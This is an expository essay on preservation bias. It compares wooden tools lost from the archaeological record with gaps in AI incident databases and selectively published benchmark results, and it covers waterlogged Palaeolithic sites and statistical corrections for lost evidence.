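# Preservation Bias in Archaeology, AI Incident Databases and Published Benchmark Results

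## How a surviving record differs from what happened

Preservation bias is the distortion of a record that occurs because some things survive better than others. The standard example comes from archaeology. Suppose people camp by a stream, use a stone flake and a sharpened wooden stick, and leave both behind. An excavator who digs there thousands of years later will usually find the flake but no sign of the stick. Going by the finds alone, the excavator would conclude that these people worked only in stone.

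Public knowledge about artificial intelligence (AI) also rests on partial records. Catalogues of AI incidents cover some of the cases in which AI systems caused harm, and published test scores cover some of what the systems can do. Archaeologists have worked for much longer on the problem of inferring events from partial records.

Wood in soil disappears quickly. Since 1938 the US Forest Service and its partners have set pine stakes in the ground at several sites to see how long they last. *Comparison of wood preservatives in stake tests* (Woodward, Hatfield and Lebow, 2011) reports that untreated stakes lasted an average of roughly six years in Wisconsin, between 1.8 and 3.6 years at the sites in the American South, and only about one year in Panama. The difference between Wisconsin and Panama is irrelevant to an excavator, who would expect to find neither stake. Stone is the main material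 that survives from the long periods before farming, according to ScARF's *The Archaeological record*, part of a research framework for Scottish archaeology. Other objects last by chance, depending on their material and where they end up. Sometimes only an indirect trace remains, such as the hole where a post stood or a spread of charcoal from a fire.

### Production, survival and recovery

Three stages lie behind any record. Production is the making of a thing or the occurrence of an event. Survival means that a trace of it lasts. Recovery means that someone finds the trace and registers it. The record is what gets through all three, and it is the only evidence available to people who did not observe the events themselves. For any one kind of thing:

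recorded number = number produced × chance of survival × chance of recovery

An invented example shows how far the record can differ from what happened. People in a region make ten wooden tools for each stone one. Half of the stone tools survive, but only one in 10,000 wooden tools does. Excavators find one in ten of the surviving tools of each kind.

| | Stone tools | Wooden tools |
|---|---|---|
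| Produced | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of survival | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Surviving | 5,000 | 10 |
| Chance of recovery | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Recorded | 500 | 1 |

The record contains 500 stone tools for each wooden one, although people made ten times as many wooden tools as stone ones. A stone tool was 5,000 times as likely to survive as a wooden one, and dividing that by ten gives the ratio of 500. Survival accounts for all of the distortion because surviving tools of both materials were equally likely to be recovered.

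To estimate how many tools of each material people made, an archaeologist divides the number found by the chance that a tool of that material survived, so any error in that chance carries over into the estimate. Suppose a record contains 500 stone tools for every wooden one, and half the stone tools survived. If one wooden tool in 1,000 survived, people made equal numbers of stone and wooden tools. If one in 100,000 survived, the same finds mean they made a hundred wooden tools for each stone one.

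Rare survival also makes an absence of finds hard to interpret. If the same people had made 10,000 wooden tools instead of 100,000, the formula would give an average of 0.1 finds, and excavators would recover no wooden tools about nine times out of ten.

Even if nothing ever rotted, the way a record is produced would distort the counts of objects, because what people throw away or leave behind differs from what they use. In *Archaeological Context and Systemic Context*, Schiffer (1972) separated objects that are still part of a society's life from those that have passed out of it and now lie where an archaeologist might find them. In his example, a person grinds with one hand stone on one slab, but may wear out six or eight hand stones before the slab needs replacing, so a rubbish heap will hold six or eight of them for each slab. Schiffer also suggested that ritual objects stay in use longer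 than everyday ones, so a site may contain few of them even if its people held rituals often. People who abandon a place gradually take the usable tools with them, whereas a catastrophe such as the one at Pompeii leaves everything where it was.

### Taphonomy and survivorship bias

Taphonomy is the study of what destroys, alters or preserves remains before anyone finds them. The Russian palaeontologist Ivan Efremov coined the word in 1940 from the Greek words for burial and law. *Taphonomy* (Blau, 2014) gives a narrower sense, the study of how dead plants and animals pass from the living surface into the ground. Many researchers now use the word more broadly, and some include changes caused by collecting and museum storage.

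In 1960 archaeologists began an experiment on decay by building a bank and ditch at Overton Down in southern England and burying a range of materials inside the bank. Butser, a centre for experimental archaeology, lists wood, leather and various cloths among them. When Jewell and Dimbleby reported the early results, they described a plan to cut through the earthwork after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and perhaps 128 years and examine the contents. Such an experiment measures real decay rates for one soil and one climate, but even 128 years is a small part of the time that a Stone Age tool spends underground.

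Survivorship bias is the mistake of treating the survivors as a fair sample of everything that started out. It is an error people make in reasoning from a record, whereas preservation bias is a property of the record itself. The usual example is the statistician Abraham Wald's work on American bombers in the Second World War. In the popular version, the military wanted to put armour where returning planes had the most holes, and Wald told them to protect the engines instead, because planes with damaged engines were the ones that did not return. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for this scene. Wald's surviving memoranda contain no advice about armour, though a note by his colleague W. Allen Wallis confirms the reasoning. The memoranda do contain a method for estimating what happened to the missing planes.

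In one worked example, 400 planes set out and 380 return. Of those that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one hit, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Assume that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, and that after each hit a plane has the same chance, q, of staying in the air. A plane that returns with two hits had a chance of q² of doing so. It therefore stands for 1/q² planes that would have come home with two hits if hits did no damage. Added up over all the groups, these must equal the 80 planes that did not return unharmed:

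32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution for q, the probability of surviving a hit, is about 0.85, so each hit brought down roughly 15% of the planes that took it. About 12 of the 20 lost planes therefore fell to their first hit. When Wald dropped the assumption that every hit is equally dangerous, he could get only upper and lower bounds from the data.

This applies the three-stage formula in reverse, giving more weight to planes that were less likely to survive. The method requires knowing the original total, which Wald had for planes at take-off but archaeologists don't have for wooden tools.

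### AI incident databases

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. An incident database is a public catalogue of such events, compiled mostly from news reports. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, an American non-profit. The AIID's *About* page gives as examples a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that causes a market crash, and a facial recognition system that leads police to arrest an innocent person. The project's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), explains that each numbered incident groups all the reports about one event. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Editors also include near misses, and they do not check every claim. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident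 Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the contents as "publicly documented allegations", so an entry establishes only that someone made an accusation in public.

The other large catalogue is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its software sorts news articles into incidents and hazards, where a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. In November 2026, the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in total.

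Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six filters between a harm and an entry in a database. They fit the three stages fairly well:

- Production: the harm occurs and is detectable.
- Survival: somebody recognises it as an AI failure, and a record of it comes into being and lasts.
- Recovery: the record reaches someone who reports it, the database picks up the report, and the event falls within the database's definition.

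The biases at these filters multiply, as the chances do in the formula. If one kind of harm were twice as likely as another to get through each of the six, it would be 64 times as likely to end up in the database. A fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates is likely to be recorded, much as a stone tool is more likely to survive than a wooden one. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a harm that would probably go unrecorded, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country marks down the residents of certain postcodes. No resident can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

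The number of harms produced depends on exposure, meaning the amount of use during which a harm could have occurred, and on how often a given amount of use leads to harm. A count of incidents combines the two, much as the number of worn-out hand stones in a heap reflects both how many people were grinding and how fast the stones wore down.

Recovery in the AI Incident Database (AIID) depends heavily on what a few people looked for. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, the first entries came from a list of links that two researchers had assembled. An assistant took key words from the links, ran Google searches and read the promising results on the first three pages. According to the same page, readers should regard the contents as representative of "public incidents" only. The lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has since contributed more than half of the incidents. In the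 summer of 2026, about fifteen of 148 new entries concerned Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated election videos had prompted a search back through the local press. The cluster therefore largely reflects that search and is very little evidence of whether Kosovo suffers more from AI than its neighbours do.

Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor at one moment in 2026, even though both probably draw on much the same news. Their definitions differ slightly, and the OECD software may split one event into several entries when the articles about it appear more than four days apart. But the same harms had happened in the world for both catalogues to record, so most of the sixfold difference must come from recovery.

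### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI models. It might consist of 500 mathematics problems, with the share of right answers as the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats benchmarks as measuring instruments that work much like exams. Researchers infer from a model's score how well it would do more generally.

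Somebody produces a benchmark score by running a model on the tasks. The score survives if that person keeps it and publishes it in a paper, an announcement or a public ranking. A reader recovers it by finding it there and adding it to a comparison. Suppose a developer tries a model on 20 benchmarks and publishes only the eight on which it beat its rivals. Even if a reader recovers all eight and nothing has decayed, the resulting record shows the model winning every time.

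Another selection happens earlier, when a benchmark's designers choose its tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning the use of whatever material was easiest to get. An archaeologist who dug only beside roads would have a similar problem. Whether the tasks represent the ability in question is a matter of construct validity, which *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) explains as how well a benchmark's data and scoring represent a task. Wooden tools offer no close parallel to this, because a stone flake in a museum drawer is an actual tool, whereas a score stands in for something else.

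### Where the views part

If the missing cases resemble the recorded ones, even a record of one case in a thousand gives the right proportions. Researchers who work with incident databases doubt that the missing cases are similar. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and that disclosure patterns may differ among other companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) warns that its 1,331 incidents involving children may overrepresent sudden, legally visible events, which reach the news more easily than slow harm does. All 1,331 accounts come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, never from the child. Some researchers are more hopeful about skewed records. Mengesha and colleagues argue that such records can still set a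 minimum for the amount of harm, and that a constant bias distorts trends less than totals.

People also disagree about whether anyone can measure how much is missing from a record. Wald knew how many planes had taken off. Archaeologists have decay experiments and a few places where wood lasts, such as waterlogged ground. For AI, the missing figures often exist, since a company can count its chatbot's conversations and a developer knows how many benchmarks it ran. Outsiders mostly cannot see those figures, so lack of access is a more common obstacle than decay.

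Gaps in a record differ in whether anyone chose them. Wood rots whatever its maker wanted, but a company that leaves out a bad score or keeps quiet about a failure has a reason to, so the resulting gap may favour the company.

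## The case that most early technology was wood and has been lost

Some archaeologists hold that early people made most of their equipment from wood, hide and fibre, and that stone looks so important only because it lasts. The argument concerns the Palaeolithic, or Old Stone Age, which began with the first stone tools between three and four million years ago and ended about 11,800 years ago. Hussain and Will (2020) note in *Materiality, Agency and Evolution of Lithic Technology* that research on this period relies heavily, and often entirely, on stone.

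The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks argues in *Four amazing Stone Age sites with wooden artifacts* that people turn to stone only when a job needs unusual hardness or an edge that stays sharp. For the earliest period, his main evidence is the behaviour of living apes. Chimpanzees use dozens of kinds of tool made from wood, stems and leaf ribs, and some combine several to get honey out of underground bees' nests. They use stone in only a couple of situations. Some groups crack nuts with it, though many others use logs, and in a few places chimpanzees throw rocks. Wild bonobos use fewer tools, all made from plants. Hawks concludes that hominins, the members of the human lineage, almost certainly used many wooden tools before they routinely flaked stone.

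If most early technology was wood and has been lost, the stone record gives a false idea of what people did as well as what they owned. Archaeologists in North America have long studied the stone points that people made there between about 13,000 and 9,000 years ago. Nash (2016), in *Where Are All the Prehistoric Women and Children?*, objects that archaeologists treat these points "as if no other technologies existed". A Clovis point, one of these types, makes at least as good a knife blade when set in a handle as it does a lance tip. The handle rots, and archaeologists who see only the point tend to write about hunting.

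### Why wood rots and what stops it

Fungi do most of the damage to wood in the ground, along with bacteria and insects. A fungus releases enzymes that break the wood down into sugars it can absorb, and to do this it needs water, oxygen and some warmth. Wood can last for a very long time if one of these is missing. Nash lists four ways in which perishable things survive:

- **Freezing** stops the fungi and locks up the water. It preserved the clothes and equipment of Ötzi, a man who died in the Alps in the Neolithic period.
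- **Constant dryness** deprives the fungi of water, as in dozens of caves in the American West.
- **Constant waterlogging** keeps out oxygen, which moves very slowly through water. Some bacteria can still attack the wood, but they work slowly.
- **Charring** turns wood into charcoal, which microbes can hardly digest. Much of the wood at Pompeii survived this way.

The protection has to be continuous. The stakes in the US Forest Service's tests rotted within years, so a few dry decades in a bog's history could destroy wood that had already lasted 100,000 years.

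Since these conditions occur only in certain places, the surviving objects also give a skewed picture of where people used them. Archaeologists have found dozens of small animal figures made from split twigs in the dry caves of the American West, and often explained them as hunting magic, partly because they come from caves. Nash replies that the figures are found in caves because twigs last there. He suggests one figure from Dolores Cave in Colorado, about 4,500 years old, may have been a child's toy of a kind once common in open-air camps.

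### Four waterlogged sites

Very little wood survives from more than 100,000 years ago. The most important finds come from four sites where the ground stayed wet.

| Site | Age in years | Wooden finds | How people reached the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalambo Falls, Zambia | At least 476,000 for the oldest | Two interlocking logs and four smaller pieces | A river cut into its bank |
| Marathousa 1, Greece | About 430,000 | Two hand-held tools | Lignite mining |
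| Schöningen, Germany | About 300,000 or 200,000 (disputed) | 187 worked pieces | Lignite mining |
| Gantangqing, China | 361,000 to 250,000 | 35 tools | Archaeological excavation |

*Evidence for the earliest structural use of wood at least 476,000 years ago* (Barham, Duller and colleagues, 2023) describes a log 1.4 metres long lying across a tree trunk at Kalambo Falls. The trunk passes through a notch that someone cut in the log. The notch measures about 13 by 11 centimetres and is covered with scraping and chopping marks. The team thinks the two pieces belonged to a platform, a walkway or the base of a dwelling, all useful on a floodplain. Luminescence dating, which measures how long grains have been buried, gave an age of 476,000 ± 23,000 years for the sand around the wood.

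The riverbank is nine metres high, and wood survives only in the lowest two metres, where the water table has always been high. The smaller pieces include a digging stick from about 390,000 years ago and a cut log from about 324,000. The paper's abstract groups a possible wedge with these younger pieces, but the main text places it in the oldest layers, with the interlocking logs. The team says it could instead be firewood or a work surface. If it is a wedge, it is an older tool than those from Marathousa 1, which their discoverers describe as the earliest hand-held wooden tools.

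Milks, Ntinou and colleagues (2026) described those tools in *Evidence for the earliest hominin use of wooden handheld tools*. Excavators had recovered 144 pieces of wood from the site, a former lakeshore, between 2015 and 2019. The team examined the wood's surfaces under microscopes and identified two tools. One is an alder stick 81 centimetres long, found among the bones of a butchered elephant. It has chopping and carving marks where someone removed the branches, and one end is rounded and frayed, probably from digging. The other is a piece of willow or poplar only 5.7 centimetres long, which someone shaped at one end and may have used to work the edges of stone tools. The team is certain about the stick and slightly less certain about the small piece.

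Five more pieces looked promising but had no clear tool marks, probably because their surfaces had decayed. Wood can therefore survive for 430,000 years without showing whether people worked it. Animal marks can also be mistaken for tool marks. A large piece of alder trunk has three long grooves that the team attributes to the claws of a carnivore, perhaps a bear. Beavers also lived at the site, so the team had to compare the tools with beaver-gnawed wood.

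Schöningen has the largest collection. *The wooden artifacts from Schöningen's Spear Horizon and their place in human evolution* (Leder, Lehmann and colleagues, 2024) lists 187 worked pieces, 62 with definite marks of working, 19 with probable marks and 106 with possible marks. They include 20 to 25 hunting weapons, among them spears up to 2.5 metres long and shorter throwing sticks. Another 35 are small tools made from split wood, perhaps for piercing or smoothing hides. The species of tree helps to check the uncertain cases, because all 187 pieces are spruce, larch or pine, and the nearest source of these was three to five kilometres from the lakeshore. Another 29 pieces of the same species have no tool marks, but Leder and colleagues consider them very likely to be artefacts because somebody must have carried them there.

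The age of the Schöningen spears is in dispute. Early estimates put them at about 400,000 years and later ones at about 300,000. In *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior*, Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues (2025) argue for about 200,000. Their method uses amino acids, the building blocks of protein, which have left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things use almost only the left-handed form, but after death some of it slowly turns into the right-handed form, so the right-handed proportion rises with age. The team measured this proportion in four of the hard lids that water snails use to close their shells, all from the same layer as the spears. It was a little higher than in lids from a German site of the last warm period before the present one, and much lower than in lids from deposits around 400,000 years old. Four lids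 are a small sample, though less certain measurements on horse teeth and tiny crustaceans agree. Milks and colleagues still use 300,000 years and mention the younger date as a proposal.

The new date changes who the people at Schöningen probably were, though not what they could make. When the spears were thought to be at least 300,000 years old, many researchers linked them to *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier species, but an age of 200,000 years fits the Neanderthals. With so few sites in the record, revising one date can change which species is credited with a whole technology.

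The oldest wooden tools found in East Asia are 35 from Gantangqing, in China's Yunnan province. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) describe the tools, most of them pine, in *300,000-year-old wooden tools from Gantangqing, southwest China*. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *300,000-Year-Old Wooden Tools Unearthed in China Rewrite Paleolithic History, Study Shows* (2025), oxygen-free mud at the edge of a lake buried them quickly. Soil on the tools contains plant starch grains, a sign that people used them to dig up roots and tubers. The University of Wollongong's *Oldest wooden artefacts ever found in East Asia* adds that four hook-shaped tools may have been used to cut roots.

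A piece of polished plank from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, more than 780,000 years old, may be a much older artefact than any of these. Barham and colleagues call it the earliest known wooden artefact, but Milks and colleagues describe it only as a possible one because nobody has re-examined it with modern methods.

### How miners and rivers decide what archaeologists find

About thirty metres of sediment covered the tools at Marathousa 1. Archaeologists would be unlikely to dig that deep on the chance of finding a wooden tool, but miners had already cut through the basin to extract lignite, a soft brown coal. A survey team discovered the site in 2013 while searching the exposed faces of the mine. Schöningen was also an opencast lignite mine. Lignite forms from peat, so its miners often dig into ancient wetlands, where wood has the best chance of surviving. At Kalambo Falls, the river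 cut through the sediment. Gantangqing seems to be the exception, but even there archaeologists found the wood only in excavations that began in 2014, thirty years after the site was discovered.

The record therefore depends on where people dig as well as on what survives. Some of the very old wood was found where people were mining coal, and equally good deposits may lie under land that nobody has had a reason to dig up. All four sites were also beside lakes or rivers. They can show how people dug for roots or ambushed horses on the shore, but they contain little evidence of how the same people used wood in the hills.

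Excavators can also fail to recognise a wooden tool they have found. Milks and colleagues think that simple sticks like the one from Marathousa 1 are easy to miss, and that other sites with good preservation have probably yielded some that nobody noticed. Systematic methods for identifying them are only about ten years old. Excavators at Schöningen had collected the small split-wood tools by 2008, but Leder and colleagues did not report them until 2024. Re-examining stored wood may therefore be a cheaper way to find more tools than digging.

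Wood that survives in the ground can still deteriorate after excavation. Hawks recounts that wooden objects from Florisbad in South Africa tended to fall apart soon after excavators removed them from the ground in the 1930s. Barham and colleagues saw at least twelve cut surfaces on one part of the upper log from Kalambo Falls during the excavation, but could make out only five after storage.

### Wear, residues and imprints

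Stone tools can preserve evidence of the wooden tools made with them. Cutting wood polishes and chips a stone edge differently from cutting meat or hide. Researchers learn to recognize the difference by using modern copies of the tools on known materials and comparing the wear under a microscope. They also look for residues, which are tiny plant fragments stuck to the stone.

Traces of woodworking on stone tools are much older than any surviving wooden object. Leder and colleagues cite two studies that together place woodworking between 2 and 1.5 million years ago, one of plant residues on tools from Peninj in Tanzania and one of wear on tools from Kanjera South in Kenya. This evidence is at least 700,000 years older than the oldest surviving worked wood if the Israeli plank is genuine, and more than a million years older if it is not. Rios-Garaizar and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Middle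 Palaeolithic wooden digging stick from Aranbaltza III, Spain* that wear on stone tools in Europe also indicates woodworking at a time from which hardly any wooden tools survive.

A similar gap exists for plant fibres in Southeast Asia. Popular Science's *Damage on 39,000-year-old tools may reveal a prehistoric 'Age of Bamboo'* describes stone tools from Tabon Cave in the Philippines that were damaged when people used them to make plants into fibre. The tools are up to 39,000 years old, while the oldest plant goods previously known from the region were fragments of mats from about 8,000 years ago.

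At Abric Romaní, a rock shelter in Spain, limestone formed around wooden objects before they decayed, and the hollows kept their shapes. Hawks describes one object with a handle and a broad, flat blade, a shape that no study of wear on stone tools could have revealed. Wear shows that somebody cut wood, but the person may have been making a spear or trimming a branch for the fire. It is therefore good evidence that people worked wood at a certain date, but poor evidence of how much they did or how skilled they were.

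### Perishable objects among recent peoples

Archaeologists also look at peoples whose equipment observers could record before it rotted. Sillitoe and Hardy (2003), quoted in the blog post *The unbearable lightness of the Paleolithic record* (2008), state that the Wola of the Papua New Guinea highlands use 255 raw materials, only one of which is chert, a stone similar to flint.

One in 255 is about 0.4%, which is stone's share of the materials the Wola used, not of their objects. A household could own fifty chert flakes and a single object made from a rare bark, and each material would still count once. The Wola are also modern people living in a forest, and hominins in Ice Age Germany may not have used a similar range of materials. Still, the count shows that people who use stone tools can depend on hundreds of other materials, few of which an archaeologist would find.

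### What "most" means

Wood and stone both survive at the waterlogged sites, so these sites allow a rough check on the claim that most early technology was wood. Stone artefacts far outnumber wooden ones at each of the three sites with published counts. Marathousa 1 has more than 2,000 stone artefacts and two wooden tools. Gantangqing has more than 3,000 stone artefacts by Hawks's account, or about 86 for each wooden tool. Schöningen has about 1,500 flints, or eight for each worked piece of wood.

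These ratios are weaker evidence against the claim than they look. Making or resharpening one stone tool produces many chips, and excavators count each chip as an artefact. Much of the stone at Marathousa 1 consists of such chips. A wooden spear counts as one object however many shavings its maker produced. People at Schöningen also split broken weapons to make smaller tools, and probably carried some wooden tools away. Even in good conditions some wood decays, as the five doubtful pieces from Marathousa 1 show.

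Still, no site has yet produced more wooden tools than stone artefacts, so the claim is hard to defend if it is about numbers of objects, though it is more convincing if it is about what people could do. Without the wood, the evidence from Schöningen would be some small, unstandardised flints and the remains of many horses, and nobody would know that its hunters had well-balanced spears.

The claim that wood came before stone is less secure. The oldest stone tools are more than three million years old, and the oldest known wooden object is over two million years younger. Hawks fills the gap by pointing to chimpanzees, which use sticks as tools. Leder and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming woodworking is as old as work in stone and bone. The assumption is reasonable, because it would be strange if the ancestors of humans had been the only great apes that did not use sticks. But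 chimpanzees strip twigs with their teeth and fingers, which is not evidence that early hominins could make anything like a spear.

### The bamboo hypothesis

Lost wood can also be used to explain too much, and the longest-running argument about this concerns East Asia. In the 1940s, the American archaeologist Hallam Movius noticed that handaxes, large stone tools with two worked faces, were common in Africa and Europe but scarce further east. The boundary became known as the Movius Line. fmerton (2026) points out in the blog post *flint vs bamboo artifacts in se asia* that the eastern sites do have stone tools, but mostly simple flakes and choppers.

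According to the bamboo hypothesis, people in the region used these simple stones to make more complex tools from bamboo, which have all rotted. *Characterisation of the use-wear resulting from bamboo working* (Xhauflair et al., 2016) points out that the hypothesis relies on indirect evidence. SMU, an American university whose researchers took part in an experiment on the question, mentions two other explanations for the simple tools: hominins may have left Africa with basic tools and then lost contact with later inventions, or the local stone may have been too poor for anything better.

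In the experiment, the archaeologists Ofer Bar-Yosef, Metin Eren and their colleagues collected cobbles in Hunan, China, and Eren made choppers and flakes from them like those at ancient sites. They used the choppers to cut bamboo into knives, and Stone Pages reports that this simple procedure could yield 20 sharp, durable knives. The knives cut meat well but not hide, according to World Archaeology's *prehistoric eco warriors of asia*, and Bar-Yosef also made bamboo spears sharp enough to kill an animal. The team also made more complex stone tools from the kind of stone that others had called poor.

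The last result is the most damaging to the rival theory that the quality of the stone explains the lack of complex tools, since a skilled person can make them from it. The bamboo hypothesis also passed a real test, because it would have failed if a chopper could not work bamboo. But the experiment shows only that prehistoric people could have made bamboo knives. Because the knives did not cut hide, people would still have needed stone for part of the butchery, and the experimenters themselves asked why anyone would make a bamboo knife to cut meat when a stone flake would do.

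Xhauflair and colleagues study the wear that working bamboo leaves on stone tools, so that researchers can test the hypothesis by looking for the same wear on ancient ones. If it is common on simple tools from the right period, people were working bamboo with them. If careful searches of well-preserved edges find none, the hypothesis becomes doubtful. The fibre-working at Tabon Cave is some support for a rich plant technology in the region, but it is at most 39,000 years old, and most of the sites that led Movius to draw his line are far older.

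Gantangqing provides a more direct test because it is the right age and its wood survived. The Chinese Academy of Sciences says the site supports the "Bamboo and Wooden Tools Hypothesis". Liu and colleagues argue more cautiously that the sophisticated wooden tools offset the apparently primitive stone ones. Their argument is fair, since archaeologists who had only the small stone scrapers would have underrated the people who lived there. But the published descriptions list pine and hardwood and do not mention bamboo. The academy also attributes the small stone tools partly to a shortage of good stone nearby, which is one of the rival explanations.

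The western sites also suggest that fine bamboo equipment is not enough to explain why people in East Asia rarely made handaxes. At Kalambo Falls in Africa, people cut and joined logs, and the same layer contains handaxes. At Schöningen, the wooden spears are elaborate but the flints are small and simple. Skilled woodworking therefore went with complex stone tools at one site and simple ones at the other.

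### When an appeal to lost evidence can be tested

Any theory about perishable objects can survive a lack of finds, because its supporters can always answer that the objects rotted, and they will often be right. That answer is acceptable as long as the theory also predicts something that would have lasted and that researchers can look for.

An absence counts against a theory to the extent that it is more likely if the theory is false than if it is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a waterlogged East Asian site with 35 wooden tools has an 80% chance of including some made of bamboo if the bamboo hypothesis is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. The chance of finding no bamboo is then 20% if the hypothesis is true and 90% if it is false, so finding none should reduce the odds on the hypothesis to 20/90 of what they were, or a little under a quarter. In ordinary soil, where bamboo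 always rots, the chance of finding none is practically 100% in both cases, so the odds stay where they were even after a hundred such sites.

The calculation assumes that bamboo lasts about as well as pine in wet mud, which researchers could test by burying both. One site is also a small sample, and people living among pines on a cool lakeshore may have had little use for bamboo. Evidence from a few more waterlogged sites in regions where bamboo grows would help this debate more than more experiments with knives.

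Comparing a missing object with an equally perishable one can also help show whether decay explains its absence. Some scholars doubt that Palaeolithic people used clubs, because archaeologists have found almost none. *The Use of Wooden Clubs and Throwing Sticks among Recent Foragers* mentions only one club-like weapon from the period, a short, heavy piece of wood from Kalambo Falls, against about 40 clubs from 19 later sites in northern and central Europe. Decay alone cannot explain why clubs are rarer than spears, since both are wood and several Palaeolithic sites have preserved spears. The shortage is therefore evidence that clubs were less common, but it is weak evidence, because one site supplied most of the spears and an unworked branch works well as a club.

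Supporters of the bamboo hypothesis can test it this way by saying in advance which sites should contain bamboo and which stone edges should show wear from it. If they explain each waterlogged site without bamboo by saying that people must have used it elsewhere, no excavation could prove them wrong.

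## Whether archaeologists can correct for what was lost

Arguments about lost wood would be easier to settle if archaeologists knew how much had disappeared. They don't know how many tools were originally made, as Wald knew how many planes had taken off, but they have something close to an original count for volcanic eruptions. Eruptions leave traces on land, where erosion gradually removes them, and also in polar ice, where it does not. Some archaeologists have used the difference between the two records to measure how fast deposits on land disappear.

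### The volcanic correction

Archaeologists mainly use this measurement to study past populations. In 1987 the archaeologist John Rick argued that a larger population leaves behind more charcoal, bone and other material suitable for radiocarbon dating, a method based on the slow decay of a form of carbon in once-living things. If that is right, the number of radiocarbon dates from each period is a rough measure of its population, an approach archaeologists call "dates as data". But older material has had longer to wash away, so a population that stayed the same size for 10,000 years would seem to have grown.

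Todd Surovell and colleagues published a correction for this in 2009. As Contreras and Codding, in *Landscape Taphonomy Predictably Complicates Demographic Reconstruction*, describe it, the method has five steps:

1. Take a large set of radiocarbon dates for volcanic deposits on land, and count the deposits of each age.
2. Count the eruptions of each age in an ice core, a long cylinder of ice drilled from an ice sheet. Eruptions throw fine particles into the air, and some of them settle on the ice, where later snow buries them.
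3. Compare the two counts. If the land has fewer old deposits than the ice core would suggest, the shortfall is a measure of loss.
4. Fit a smooth curve that gives the proportion of deposits expected to survive to each age.
5. Divide the number of archaeological dates of each age by that proportion.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the ice contains traces of 50 eruptions from a recent millennium and 50 from a much older one, so volcanoes were equally active in both. Geologists have dated 40 deposits on land from the recent millennium and five from the older one. A deposit from the older millennium was therefore one-eighth as likely to survive and be recorded in the database. The correction assumes that archaeological material disappears at about the same rate as volcanic deposits.

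Bluhm and Surovell (2018), in *Validation of a global model of taphonomic bias using geologic radiocarbon ages*, repeated the exercise with dates from deposits that had nothing to do with volcanoes, and got a similar curve. ADMUR's *Radiocarbon dataset from Bluhm and Surovell 2018* contains 2,421 usable dates from their work. The journal first printed their equation with an error. The corrected version is:

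n(t) = 8589.83 × (t + 1020.62)^(−1.198)

- **t** is the age of a deposit in years.
- **n(t)** is the relative number of deposits of that age that the curve predicts.
- **8589.83** sets the overall scale. It cancels out when anyone compares two ages.
- **1020.62** is a number of years added to the age. It keeps the curve from shooting up to infinity as the age approaches zero.
- **−1.198** sets how steeply the numbers fall with age.

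The formula gives 0.942 for deposits 1,000 years old and 0.123 for deposits 10,000 years old. If production was constant, about 7.6 times as many deposits should survive from 1,000 years ago as from 10,000 years ago. Finding 76 dates from around 1,000 years ago and ten from around 10,000 years ago is therefore not evidence that the population grew.

Loss slows with age. Between 1,000 and 10,000 years the predicted number falls by a factor of 7.6, but over the next 9,000 years it only halves. The guide to ADMUR, a software package for modelling ancient populations, attributes this to later sediment, which gradually covers and protects material that was first exposed on the surface.

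### How well the curve is known

The ADMUR guide also describes a reanalysis of both sets of dates. The original studies had treated each radiocarbon date as a single point, ignoring its margin of error, and had given no range of uncertainty for the numbers in their equations. When ADMUR's developers included these uncertainties, many different pairs of values for the added years and the exponent fitted almost equally well. The best pairs differed significantly between the volcanic and non-volcanic dates, although the resulting curves looked much alike. The figure of 1020.62 is therefore much less precise than its two decimal places suggest, but the general shape of the curve is more reliable.

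The Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, may fit better than Surovell's curve. Brown and Hanowell (2016), in *Everything is not yet lost*, compared the two on the volcanic dates. The Weibull curve did better on the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the better score must have come from a closer fit. The choice matters most for very old material, because beyond some age a Weibull curve always falls faster than one of Surovell's type, which implies heavier losses and a larger correction.

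Both of the original studies used only dates between 1,000 and 40,000 years old. Even on the youngest estimate, the Schöningen spears are five times as old as the upper limit. Applying the curve to the oldest wooden tools would therefore mean extending it far beyond the dates it was based on.

### Landscapes with different histories

Surovell and colleagues offered their curve as a first approximation and recommended that archaeologists build local ones. Many have used the global curve anyway, often without showing that it suits their region. Contreras and Codding object that loss depends on landscape taphonomy, or how geological processes across a landscape determine which sites survive and which archaeologists can reach. A river may wash away every old campsite on its floodplain while the sites on a rocky terrace above it hardly change.

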